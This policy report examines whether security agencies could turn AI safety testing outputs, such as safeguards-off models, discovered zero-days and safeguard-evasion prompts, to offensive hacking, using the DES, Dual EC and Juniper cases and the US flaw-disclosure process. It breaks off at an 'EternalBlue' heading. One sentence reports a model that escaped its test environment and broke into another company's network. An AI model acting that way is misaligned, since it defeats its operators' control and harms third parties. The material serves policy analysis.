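# Security agencies and the offensive use of defensive AI safety work

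## What safety work produces and why security agencies want it

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how people can prevent it. Much of the work is testing. Before a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind releases a new model, its own staff and outside evaluators test whether the model can break into computer networks, help someone build a biological weapon or escape its operators' control. These tests are usually called dangerous-capability evaluations.

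Governments take part because they have knowledge the companies lack, much of it secret, such as how a state hacking team works or which steps in making a weapon are hard. By May 2026, the US government's testing center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Some of the agencies involved also break into foreign computers, which raises the worry that a model, tool or finding shared for defense will end up being used for attack. This report calls that diversion. Researchers trying to make AI less dangerous may be contributing to one of its dangers if diversion is common. But if it is rare or would change little, refusing to work with security agencies would deprive defenders of help without any benefit.

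### The agencies

The same few bodies recur in the American and British debate.

- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, attacks foreign networks and also protects the US government's most sensitive systems. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the agency's page on its AI security unit, describes a defensive mission that staff pursue with a "hacker mindset".
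- US Cyber Command is the military command for operations on computer networks. General Joshua Rudd leads both it and the NSA, as The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* notes.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal systems and helps states and infrastructure operators defend theirs.
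- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), industry's main government contact for model testing. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI.
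- The Department of Energy's nuclear laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain American nuclear weapons.
- GCHQ is Britain's communications intelligence agency. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is its defensive arm.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government's main tester of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. It has no direct power to regulate.

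Their work overlaps. In November 2024 the Commerce center set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force, whose first members included the NSA, CISA and ten Energy Department laboratories. Members build evaluations together and run joint red-teaming exercises, in which staff play the attacker, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. NSA specialists may therefore work on a test led by a civilian standards body. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) relayed a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should handle evaluations.

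### What an attacker could take from safety work

Companies train their public models to refuse harmful requests, and they add filters. A tester who meets a refusal learns little about what the model could do without it. Developers therefore give evaluators safeguards-off access, meaning a version with the refusals and filters reduced or removed. NIST describes this as frequent practice. An attacker would prefer that version for the same reason. Evaluators who reach the model through the company's servers can use it but cannot copy it, and they can lose access overnight. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 for a time during an export-control dispute. It would be much harder to take back a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) stored on a government machine.

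The advantage of such access fades fairly quickly. Anthropic restricted the first Mythos model in April 2026 because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and The Decoder reports the company's estimate that comparable tools could be widely available within six to 24 months.

Evaluation tasks are files that can be copied in seconds. Someone building an attacking agent can use a good hacking test to see where the agent fails and train it again. Test scores also help buyers choose between models. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the defense contractor Booz Allen, ranks models in a "Cyber Weapon Index" and urges the United States to speed up both offense and defense. Booz Allen has a vested interest in that recommendation.

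Tasks and scores become outdated within months. In April 2026 AISI tested a Claude model on a simulated attack against a small, weakly defended network. It then built harder simulations in consultation with the NCSC. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards disabled, have since solved the hardest of these simulations in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same summer, failed every attempt. The NCSC's deputy technology chief cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization.

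Testing also finds software flaws. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, for which no patch exists. An exploit is code or a method that uses a flaw to make a system do what its owner does not want. Finding a flaw does not always mean being able to exploit it. When Anthropic and US intelligence agencies tested classified government systems with Mythos, the model identified vulnerabilities within hours, but an official told reporters that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The testing ran through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving selected organizations Mythos so that they can secure important software. Anthropic said that partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to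 TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*. A description of a flaw fits in an email and may stay valuable for years if nobody reports the flaw, but it loses most of its value once the maker issues a patch and users install it.

Evaluators also look for ways to defeat a model's safeguards, such as a wording that gets the model to answer a request it should refuse. A draft bill from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) lists such attacks as AI vulnerabilities, along with data poisoning and model theft. Used offensively, they can get forbidden help from a commercial model or subvert an AI system that an opponent relies on. Anyone can copy a prompt exactly, but it may stop working as soon as the developer retrains the model, whereas a general technique can keep working on several successive models.

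Threat models are written accounts of who might attack, by what steps, and where defenders are weakest. They too are easy to copy, and those describing power stations or laboratories go out of date slowly because such facilities change less often than software. A professional intelligence service probably gains less from a threat model than an amateur would. Pooling threat models is also risky. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that concentrating sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers.

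Trained people are the only output of safety work that nobody can copy, and they are the output that lasts longest. An evaluator who has spent a year getting models to hack takes that skill to the next employer, and deletion rules can't remove it. People move both ways between security agencies and AI organizations. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, according to The Washington Times (2025), and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became AISI's interim director, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Anthropic has placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to adapt Mythos and support its use, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*.

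"We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry event in August 2026, according to Defense One. Defense alone would explain much of this interest, because an agency that protects classified networks needs to know what a model can find in them before a foreign service runs a similar model. But Charles Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, expects AI to become essential for faster decisions in offensive operations, The Decoder reports.

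### The argument in five premises

For the worry to justify a change in how safety researchers behave, five things have to be true of whatever they share.

1. Safety work yields things that are useful for attack (usefulness).
2. The partner that receives them has an offensive mandate (receiver).
3. Nothing reliable stops them passing from defensive to offensive use (passage).
4. The agency would not otherwise have had them (difference).
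5. The offensive use leaves the world less safe from AI (harm).

The argument needs all five premises to be true, so moderate doubts add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the conclusion only about 33% (0.8⁵). The premises are surely not independent, and their truth varies from one output to another, so the figure is only an illustration.

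In a hypothetical case, CAISI's evaluators receive an unreleased model with its safeguards off and have it search the software of a common office router for flaws. After a few hours, the model finds that a malformed message lets a stranger run commands on the router, and it writes working code to send that message. The evaluators only wanted to measure how well the model hacks, but they now have a zero-day and an exploit for it.

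A router flaw found during safety testing would be useful to a security agency, because foreign ministries may run the same router. Few people dispute that hacking capabilities can serve both defense and attack. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, told Congress that the cyber capabilities of advanced models are "inherently dual-use", in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026). If an NSA specialist has joined the evaluation team, the agency also receives the findings.

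The specialist could now tell colleagues who run operations against foreign networks about the flaw. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, invites developers to give the government early access to models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the protections for that access: confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These mainly guard against leaks and theft. None is a purpose limit, a rule that the recipient may use what it learns only for stated ends. The government does have a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, but it can decide to keep the flaw secret. If the evaluators tell the router's maker before anyone else, and the maker issues a patch, the flaw loses most of its value for attack before the specialist's message matters.

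The difference premise looks weaker in this case because the NSA already uses versions of Mythos. If its own analysts would have found the router flaw a week later, the evaluation saved them one week. In June 2026, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the Trump administration, in a letter that the Associated Press quoted, that Anthropic's Mythos models are "quite good" at finding flaws and weaponizing exploits, but not uniquely so. The premise is stronger for a version of an unreleased model with its safeguards off, which nobody can buy.

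Harm is the hardest question to settle. If the NSA keeps the flaw secret, the router stays vulnerable in hospitals, banks and perhaps the offices of AI companies, where a criminal could find the same flaw. An AI agent out of its operators' control could find it too, which links an ordinary hoarded flaw to the risk from AI in particular. Booz Allen describes the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which a model discovered new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another company's production network. But the NSA might instead use the flaw for three weeks against a group that steals model weights, then report it to the maker. The diversion would still be real in that case, but it may well make the world safer.

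### Diversion, redirection and buying a model

Diversion occurs when something is put to a different use after it has been shared. Redirection occurs when a security partner's money, access or priorities change what safety researchers study. For example, a team that planned to spend the year studying whether AI agents deceive their operators might build hacking simulations instead because an agency offers funding and data for them. The research on deception would then not get done, even though no finding had been diverted. CAISSI's remit shows how priorities can narrow: it is to focus on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. This is evidence of a government's priorities, but it does not show that an attack agency set them.

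An agency that buys a commercial model and hacks with it has not diverted it, provided that the seller agreed to that use. The word "access" can make purchase hard to distinguish from diversion because, as Defense One points out, it can mean using a model through the company's service, running a version inside a government environment, or receiving one for security testing. These kinds of access overlap in the case of Mythos. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* contrasts the NSA's reported use of the model with Anthropic's offer of it to selected institutions so that they can build defenses. If Anthropic's engineers are helping the agency adapt the model, as the Financial Times reported, the company presumably knows what the agency wants it for, and the case looks more like supply than diversion. It is unclear whether those engineers take part in live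 operations.

A seller can write limits into a contract. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists three limits for the company's agreement with the Defense Department, on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. None is about offensive hacking.

### Who holds the worry and who rejects it

Published critics mostly address problems related to diversion rather than diversion itself. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI companies and safety organizations of "safety revisionism", the replacement of traditional safety methods with ill-defined ones that speed up military use of AI. This is closer to redirection. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objects that the administration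 treats model safety as a national security matter needing secrecy, which overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. An OpenAI employee wrote in a personal post, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), that the company should put science, health care and education ahead of weapons or spying, and was glad that OpenAI would not work with the NSA for the time being.

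Supporters of partnership believe the same exchanges help defenders. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight* interprets the June order as an attempt to give defenders a head start while delaying adversaries. The NSA argues that information also flows from the agency to companies. An agency official told The Washington Times (2024) that it wanted to share what it knew about states targeting AI so that companies could disrupt the activity. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for more of this, including continuing intelligence sharing and joint analysis between agencies and AI companies.

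Others doubt that withholding anything would matter. *Some Comments on Recent AI Safety Developments*, a forum post, argues that security agencies probably have the consumer models already, and that demonstrating such capabilities and then denying them to the agencies would be "both unviable and unwise". This objection to the difference premise is stronger for products on open sale than for an unreleased model or an unreported flaw. Advocates of a stronger American offense, including Booz Allen, can accept the usefulness, receiver, passage and even difference premises, but they dispute the harm premise because they think the United States is safer if it gets these capabilities first.

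## One agency charged with both attack and defense

The NSA has the offensive mandate that the receiver premise requires. An AI developer can't conclude much from that alone, because a large agency can keep its departments apart. The premise matters only if the agency's offensive staff obtain what its defensive staff receive, or influence the advice that the defensive staff give. The NSA has advised civilians on security since the 1970s, and its advice on two encryption standards is a good test of whether either happens.

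### Why the missions share people, and why they collide

Breaking and building ciphers take the same mathematics, and people who break into networks know which defenses slow them down. The NSA argues that its two missions "complement each other" and make it better at detecting threats. Some critics partly agree. The President's Review Group, which President Obama appointed in 2013 after the contractor Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents, wanted to split up the agency but agreed that experts learn from both penetrating systems and trying to block penetration.

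During the Cold War the two missions seldom conflicted. The Soviet Union and its allies mostly communicated over their own separate systems, so the NSA could exploit a weakness there without leaving Americans exposed to it. Today a foreign ministry, an American hospital and the Pentagon may all run the same software, so a weakness in it would expose all three.

The Review Group explained that this became harder to manage once civilians used the same systems as the military. When only the military used a system, commanders could secretly order their units to fix it while the NSA kept exploiting the same weakness abroad. Nobody can secretly order millions of civilian owners to install a patch, and publishing one protects them but also reveals the flaw to every foreign target. Attackers and defenders inside the agency therefore want opposite things from the same discovery, and the panel worried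 that staff who had found a flaw in a product would be reluctant to see it fixed.

### A cipher made stronger and weaker at once

In 1972 the National Bureau of Standards, the forerunner of NIST, decided that the country needed a commercial encryption standard. It asked the NSA for help because the agency had a near monopoly on serious cryptographic expertise, according to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011). NSA officials disagreed about whether to help, since a good public cipher would protect American banks but might protect people the agency wanted to spy on. The bureau chose a design from IBM, which had been working on encryption for cash machines. The design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

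DES encrypts a message in 64-bit blocks, over 16 rounds, using a secret 56-bit key. In each round the data pass through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. The rest of the cipher is linear and could be undone with simple algebra, so its security depends heavily on the tables' contents.

Badly chosen tables would have exposed DES to an attack called differential cryptanalysis, which no one had yet published. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt many pairs of messages, *a* and *b*, that differ in a known way. The cipher mixes in the key *k* with an operation called XOR (written ⊕), and the key drops out when the attacker compares the two messages:

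(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The attacker can follow the difference between two messages without knowing the key. If an S-box often turns one input difference into the same output difference, the attacker can guess how the difference will change over all the rounds. Message pairs that match the guess reveal bits of the key.

The designers chose tables that make such guesses unreliable. For any input difference there are 32 possible pairs of inputs, and no more than eight of them may produce the same output difference. Each S-box that the difference passes through therefore cuts the attacker's chance of a correct guess to a quarter or less, and the wiring between rounds forces the difference through many S-boxes. The cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later published the attack and estimated that it would need about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ chosen messages to break DES. Coppersmith (1994),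 one of the IBM designers, considered that infeasible in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. He also disclosed that the team had known about the attack by 1974.

The NSA also pushed for a shorter key, however, which made the cipher easier to break. An attacker with no shortcut can try every key, and each bit removed from the key halves the work. IBM had been considering 64 bits, the NSA wanted 48, and they settled on 56. That left about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible keys, 256 times fewer than a 64-bit key would have allowed. Participants at a government workshop in 1976 disagreed about how soon a machine could search them all. Most thought that building one would cost $10 to $12 million and take two to ten years, and that each search would then take between six months and ten years. By 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had built a machine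 for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days.

Accounts differ on how much of the strengthening was the NSA's work. "We had to change the S-boxes," Dickie George, technical director of the agency's defensive side, told a conference in 2011, as Route Fifty reported. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) credits the NSA only with indirect help on the S-boxes, and finds that the agency persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough. Coppersmith mentions technical advice from the NSA. George and Coppersmith both had reputations at stake, and the committee relied partly on interviews with the people involved. But all three deny that the NSA planted a hidden weakness, and decades of public attempts to break DES have not revealed one.

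The agency helped block an attack available to any clever opponent but left open one that mainly required money. A suspicious reader will conclude that the NSA wanted a cipher only a rich government could break. George's more innocent explanation was that nobody expected DES to stay in use so long. Most of the scientists the Senate committee consulted thought it adequate for at least five to ten years, but the government didn't adopt a successor until 2001.

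The handling of the design rules is closer to diversion. IBM knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers and used that knowledge to design a stronger cipher. After discussions with the NSA, the company kept its reasoning secret because, according to Coppersmith, publishing it would have revealed the attack and made the United States lose an advantage over other countries. Other designers who could have defended against the attack therefore didn't learn of it from IBM. The NSA probably gained no new weapon, since Coppersmith's account suggests it already knew of the attack. Of the five premises, the passage premise looks true here and the difference premise looks false.

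### A random-number generator with a possible master key

Encryption software needs numbers that outsiders can't guess, especially for making keys. A program called a random-number generator expands a small secret, its internal state, into a long stream of numbers that look random. Anyone who learns the state can compute the rest of the stream and any keys made from it.

The NSA designed a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC). It uses points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but there is no known practical way to work backward from the result to the number. The standard fixes two public points, *P* and *Q*. At each step, the generator multiplies *Q* by its secret state *s* and outputs most of the result as random bits. It also multiplies *P* by *s* to get its next state.

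Suppose that the person who chose the points first picked a secret number *d* and set *P* = *dQ*. That person sees one output, tries the possibilities for the small missing part, and so recovers *sQ*. Multiplying by *d* then gives

*d* × *sQ* = *s* × *dQ* = *sP*

which is the generator's next state. From one output, whoever knows *d* can predict everything that follows. Everyone else sees numbers that look random.

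NIST published Dual EC in June 2006 as one of several recommended generators, and the American and international standards bodies ANSI and ISO adopted it too, even though it was much slower than the alternatives and its output was less random (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015, *Dual EC*). Companies that sell to the US government look for NIST-approved algorithms, so a place in the standard could get a poor generator into real products. An attacker hoping to exploit the 2006 version would have found its output difficult to predict when users mixed in extra input of their own. A revision in March 2007 added a step that got around this, according to *Dual EC DRBG*, a Project Bullrun site where cryptographers collected their analyses. Tanja Lange noticed only in January 2014 that the step was a later addition.

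In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed in a short conference talk that someone who knew *d* could recover the state from a single output. They couldn't show that anyone knew *d*, and NIST kept recommending Dual EC for another six years.

Snowden's documents provided much of the missing evidence about intent. In September 2013 The New York Times used them to report that a NIST standard had a "fatal weakness", and strongly implied that the NSA had engineered it. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz, Garman and colleagues, 2018) identifies the standard as Dual EC. Bernstein and colleagues conclude from reports on two NSA programs, Bullrun and the SIGINT Enabling Project, that Dual EC was part of a systematic effort by the agency.

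This does not prove that the NSA held *d*, and nobody has published the number. Michael Wertheimer, who had led research at the agency, wrote in 2015 that its continued support for Dual EC after 2007 was regrettable, but he did not admit to a back door. The Review Group wrote that it knew of no government-made vulnerability in widely sold software that exposed users to "criminal hackers or foreign governments", but a back door that only the NSA could open would not contradict that statement. Still, the leaked documents and the odd design make a deliberate back door the most likely explanation.

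### How intruders changed the lock at Juniper

The NSA uses the term NOBUS ("nobody but us") for a weakness it believes only it can exploit. Dual EC seems an ideal example, because it can't be exploited without *d*. But Juniper Networks' use of Dual EC shows how that reasoning can fail.

Organizations including the federal government used Juniper's NetScreen devices for virtual private networks (encrypted links between offices or staff). In October 2008, Juniper added Dual EC to the devices' operating system, ScreenOS. As precautions, it replaced the standard's *Q* with its own and intended to pass the output through a second generator so that nobody outside would see the raw output.

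Because of a programming error, the second generator never ran. The same release also lengthened a number that each device sends openly when it sets up a connection, from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs about 26 bytes of raw output to recover the state, so only the longer number was useful. As far as Checkoway and colleagues know, Juniper's own engineers made all these changes. The company has not explained why it chose Dual EC or how it generated its *Q*.

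In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced its *Q* with another, presumably one for which they knew *d*. They needed to alter only that constant and the expected result of a self-test. Juniper shipped the altered software until December 2015. Testing could not have caught the change, because the output looked as random as before. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed that the attack worked by buying a Juniper device, installing a *Q* of their own and decrypting its connections using only recorded traffic.

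No one outside Juniper knows whether anybody could have exploited its original *Q*, so the NSA may never have read any NetScreen traffic. The programming error was hardly the agency's fault either. But the intruders were able to eavesdrop on American government equipment by changing a constant. Without a generator like Dual EC already in place, they would have had to make much larger changes and run a greater risk of discovery.

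### What NIST changed, and why it matters for CAISI

NIST withdrew its recommendation of Dual EC in September 2013 and dropped the generator from the revised standard in 2015. Its outside advisory committee urged it to hire more cryptographers so that it could evaluate the NSA's advice and reject it where necessary. In 2016 NIST published principles for making cryptographic standards, including openness and transparency. Federal law still requires it to consult the NSA. Checkoway and colleagues also wanted product testing reformed, because a government-accredited laboratory had certified ScreenOS without noticing that its second generator never ran.

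CAISI is part of NIST and depends on the NSA in a similar way. Its evaluators presumably know less than NSA staff about how states break into networks, and the NSA belongs to its testing task force. The Dual EC case is evidence that the NSA was probably willing to exploit its position as a trusted defensive adviser, which makes its assurances about shared AI findings harder to accept without checks. But the case is not an example of diversion, because the NSA influenced a civilian standard rather than taking findings from a civilian test. A comparable abuse in AI would be for the NSA to give advice that steered evaluators away from a type of attack it wanted to keep using.

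NIST responded by letting outsiders examine the work. Shumow and Ferguson could analyze Dual EC because NIST had published it, although NIST then ignored their warning. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, the June 2026 executive order tells the NSA to test models' hacking ability with a classified benchmark, which outsiders can't examine.

### Splitting the agency, and merging it instead

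The Review Group recommended that the NSA become purely a foreign intelligence agency. The NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, would move to a new agency within the Defense Department and stop reporting through intelligence channels. The group would have preferred to make the directorate the core of the Department of Homeland Security's cyber defense, but it expected Congress to resist moving the budget.

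The panel's main reason was conflict of interest. It also noted that a successful spying operation produces intelligence that senior managers see, while a year of good defense produces little that anyone notices, so ambitious people in a merged agency will tend to favor offense even if no one orders them to. The panel also found that outside experts no longer trusted the NSA's commitment to defense, which made it harder for the agency to help the companies that own most of the infrastructure.

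The NSA did the reverse in 2016, when a reorganization called NSA21 dissolved the Information Assurance Directorate and combined defensive and offensive work in a single operations directorate. Curtis Dukes, who led the defensive work, told reporters that "the mission will continue", according to CyberScoop's *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense*. emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President’s Review Group Recommendation* (2016) objected that such a choice would shape national cybersecurity for years and deserved more than a mostly secret review by the intelligence committees. Snowden said that an agency that treats defense as an afterthought is a "National Spying Agency".

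The NSA partly reversed course in October 2019, when it opened a Cybersecurity Directorate. This gave defense its own leader and public face again, though the directorate was meant to bring intelligence and cyber defense closer together. In September 2023 the agency added an AI Security Center on the defensive side, as a point of contact for AI companies and researchers. It now calls its AI security unit the Super Intelligence Security Center. A developer who works with that unit deals with defensive staff, and the receiver premise is weaker for those staff than for the NSA as a whole.

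The combination of attack and defense is even stronger at the top, where the director of the NSA has also led US Cyber Command since the command began work in 2010. The Review Group wanted to end this arrangement, arguing that military doctrine does not normally put the intelligence function in control of combat. The Obama administration decided to keep it before the panel's report was public, and in 2016 Congress set conditions that the Pentagon must meet before separating the posts. Supporters of a single leader argue that operations against foreign networks depend on NSA intelligence, and that one person can settle conflicts between spying and fighting faster than two. But the same person also oversees the defensive staff who receive models and findings from AI companies.

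### The British arrangement

Britain faced the same choice in 2016 and partly separated the two roles. It created the NCSC out of GCHQ's older defensive arm and several other bodies, and gave it a chief executive, its own London office and a public role advising companies and citizens. The NCSC remains part of GCHQ, whose director is responsible for both spying and defense. GCHQ also runs the National Cyber Force, the country's offensive unit, jointly with the Ministry of Defence.

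The NCSC therefore has a real incentive not to pass companies' problem reports to GCHQ's offensive staff, because doing so would put its defensive reputation at risk, but there is no legal barrier. France and Germany went further and put national cyber defense in agencies outside their foreign intelligence services. When AISI consults the NCSC about its hacking simulations, the receiver premise applies roughly as it does to the NSA's defensive staff, though the separation between defense and offense is somewhat more visible.

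### Do attackers make the best defenders?

The argument for keeping the missions together is that attackers know best what needs defending. The history of DES partly supports this argument. A civilian bureau with little expertise in cryptography got a cipher that withstood an attack not yet publicly known, and the NSA's approval helped make that cipher a standard. In January 2020, the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate reported a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft instead of keeping it for offensive use.

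But IBM's designers, who were not spies, also knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, so the knowledge that made DES strong was less exclusive to the NSA than it would have to be for the argument to hold. The NSA's offensive interests were also already affecting its defensive advice on DES, through the short key and the secrecy about the design.

Dual EC is much harder to reconcile with the argument. The people who best understood how to attack a random-number generator were advising on a standard for one, and the result was probably a deliberate weakness. A separate spy agency could have lobbied the standards bodies just as well, as defenders of the merged agency can point out, but NIST would then have had another expert agency to consult, one with no interest in reading the traffic. However, a spy agency with no defensive duties has less reason to pass on what it learns. The Review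 Group insisted that the two sides could and must keep collaborating after a separation, but it did not explain what would make the spies cooperate.

The argument also depends on how scarce expertise in attack is. In 1972 the standards bureau could find it almost nowhere else. AI developers today have their own hackers, can hire outside testers and understand their models better than any agency does. The NSA's distinctive contribution is intelligence about what foreign services are doing, and it can share much of that with developers without receiving a model in return.

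## Deciding whether to fix or keep a software flaw

Since 2010, US government agencies have used a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to tell a product's maker about a newly found flaw or keep it for spying, policing or military operations. In Washington, "equities" are the interests an agency has at stake. The passage premise depends heavily on the VEP because it is the main formal barrier between the government's hackers and a flaw that a CAISI evaluator's model happens to find.

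The government kept the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which it uses to decide whether to disclose software flaws, secret until 2014. That year, researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that websites use to encrypt traffic, and Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the spy agencies, denied the report and revealed the VEP to show that the government would have disclosed such a flaw. But agencies had barely used the process. Michael Daniel, a former cybersecurity adviser to President Obama, recalled in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that from 2010 to 2013 only the NSA reviewed the flaws it found, and it did so internally.

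### From discovery to decision

A lawsuit made the original rules public in 2016, and the first Trump administration replaced them in November 2017. The new charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), applies when the government learns of a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. It defines a flaw as publicly known once the product's maker knows about it.

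Under that definition, evaluators testing an AI take the flaw outside the process if they tell the router's maker straight away, so no board can vote to keep it secret. But an operation can then use the flaw in the weeks before a patch arrives without needing a board's approval.

If the software's maker doesn't know about the flaw, the agency that found it sends a description to the secretariat of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process and recommends disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. They have five business days to say whether they agree, and any that disagree then have seven more to reach an agreement with the agency that found the flaw. If they can't, the Equities Review Board decides, by vote if necessary. An agency that loses the vote can contest the result.

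After a decision to disclose, the agency should tell the software's maker within seven business days. If the board decides to keep the flaw, it must reconsider that decision every year until someone discloses or fixes the flaw. If the government learns that criminals or foreign states are exploiting the flaw, the board has one business day to decide again. The board can also choose something in between, such as warning only selected organizations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

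The board includes the CIA, the ODNI, the Office of Management and Budget, and the departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Energy, and Commerce (CAISI's parent department). The NSA and Cyber Command take part through the Defense Department. Software companies and the public have no seats. The National Security Council oversees the process.

The NSA is also the secretariat, so it receives every submission, circulates it and keeps the records. A flaw that a civilian agency submits therefore reaches the NSA first, though the role doesn't give the NSA an extra vote.

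Some flaws never reach the board because the charter makes exceptions for agreements with partners and for sensitive operations. An agency can withhold a flaw that it bought under a nondisclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding, but it must report the exclusion to the board's chair. Zero Day points out that a seller needs a nondisclosure agreement when it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exception therefore covers flaws that other buyers are especially likely to have. It is unclear whether a confidentiality clause in an AI testing agreement would also count as a partner restriction.

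### What the board weighs

Under the charter, the case for disclosure is stronger when many people rely on the product, an attacker could do serious damage, others are likely to find the flaw, and the maker would issue a patch that users would install. The case for keeping the flaw secret depends on how useful it is for intelligence or law enforcement and whether other methods would work as well. Agencies also consider how companies and allied governments would react if they learned that the US government had known about the flaw.

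The charter doesn't assign weights to these considerations. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that even software makers struggle to estimate the risk from a flaw, because they don't know how many other companies have built the code into medical devices or banking machines. She doubts the government can estimate it any better.

Rob Joyce, the White House official who released the 2017 charter, had previously run the NSA's hacking unit. He argued that some secret flaws let the government pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017). This argument is serious because a secret flaw in a foreign service's servers may be the only way to find out that the service is stealing the weights of AI models.

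The argument for keeping a flaw secret is easiest to accept when the flaw passes the NSA's "nobody but us" (NOBUS) test, meaning that only the NSA is thought able to exploit it. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, argued that if exploiting a weakness in encryption takes acres of supercomputers that no other country has, the NSA has no duty to get it fixed. A method that depends on access to particular undersea cables could also pass the test.

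Nothing about an ordinary programming error prevents others from exploiting it once they find it, because an exploit is just code that anyone can run. The NSA's advantage over its rivals therefore depends on having more or better people looking for such flaws, and AI models are making that skill easier to acquire.

### What the disclosure figures leave out

In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, counting only products made or used in the United States. The other 9% included flaws that makers had fixed before the NSA told them and flaws it kept for national security reasons.

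The first official count, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, shows that the government disclosed 39 flaws to makers or the public in fiscal year 2023. Agencies had submitted 29 of them for the first time, and the other ten were flaws the board had kept in earlier years and then reconsidered. Congress requires the office to publish how many of the disclosed flaws makers have patched, but the intelligence agencies don't collect that number.

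The appendix omits the number of flaws the government kept. If the government disclosed 90% of first-time submissions that year, 29 disclosures would imply that it kept about three. The ten older flaws would then equal about three years' worth of kept flaws. That would be a small stockpile, but the calculation assumes the 90% figure, which outsiders can't check.

Even an accurate figure for the percentage of flaws an agency discloses would not show how dangerous the withheld flaws are. A flaw in Windows counts the same as one in an obscure printer, so an agency could disclose nine out of ten flaws and still keep the most dangerous one. The percentage also excludes flaws that agencies exempt from review, and a flaw can count as disclosed even if the agency exploited it for six years before reporting it.

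The law requires only the reporting, and the rest of the process is policy that a president can change by notifying the intelligence committees. Jason Healey, a scholar at Columbia University and former government cybersecurity strategist, told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the second Trump administration making secrecy the default.

Britain has a similar procedure, run within GCHQ, which published an outline of it in 2018. The head of the NCSC, GCHQ's defensive arm, chairs the committee that oversees it, so a defender has more formal influence than in Washington. Since 2022 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, an independent judicial overseer, has also been responsible for reviewing how the process works, a role with no equivalent in the American process. But the American board includes departments with no spying role, while the British decision is much more concentrated in one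 agency.

### EternalBlue

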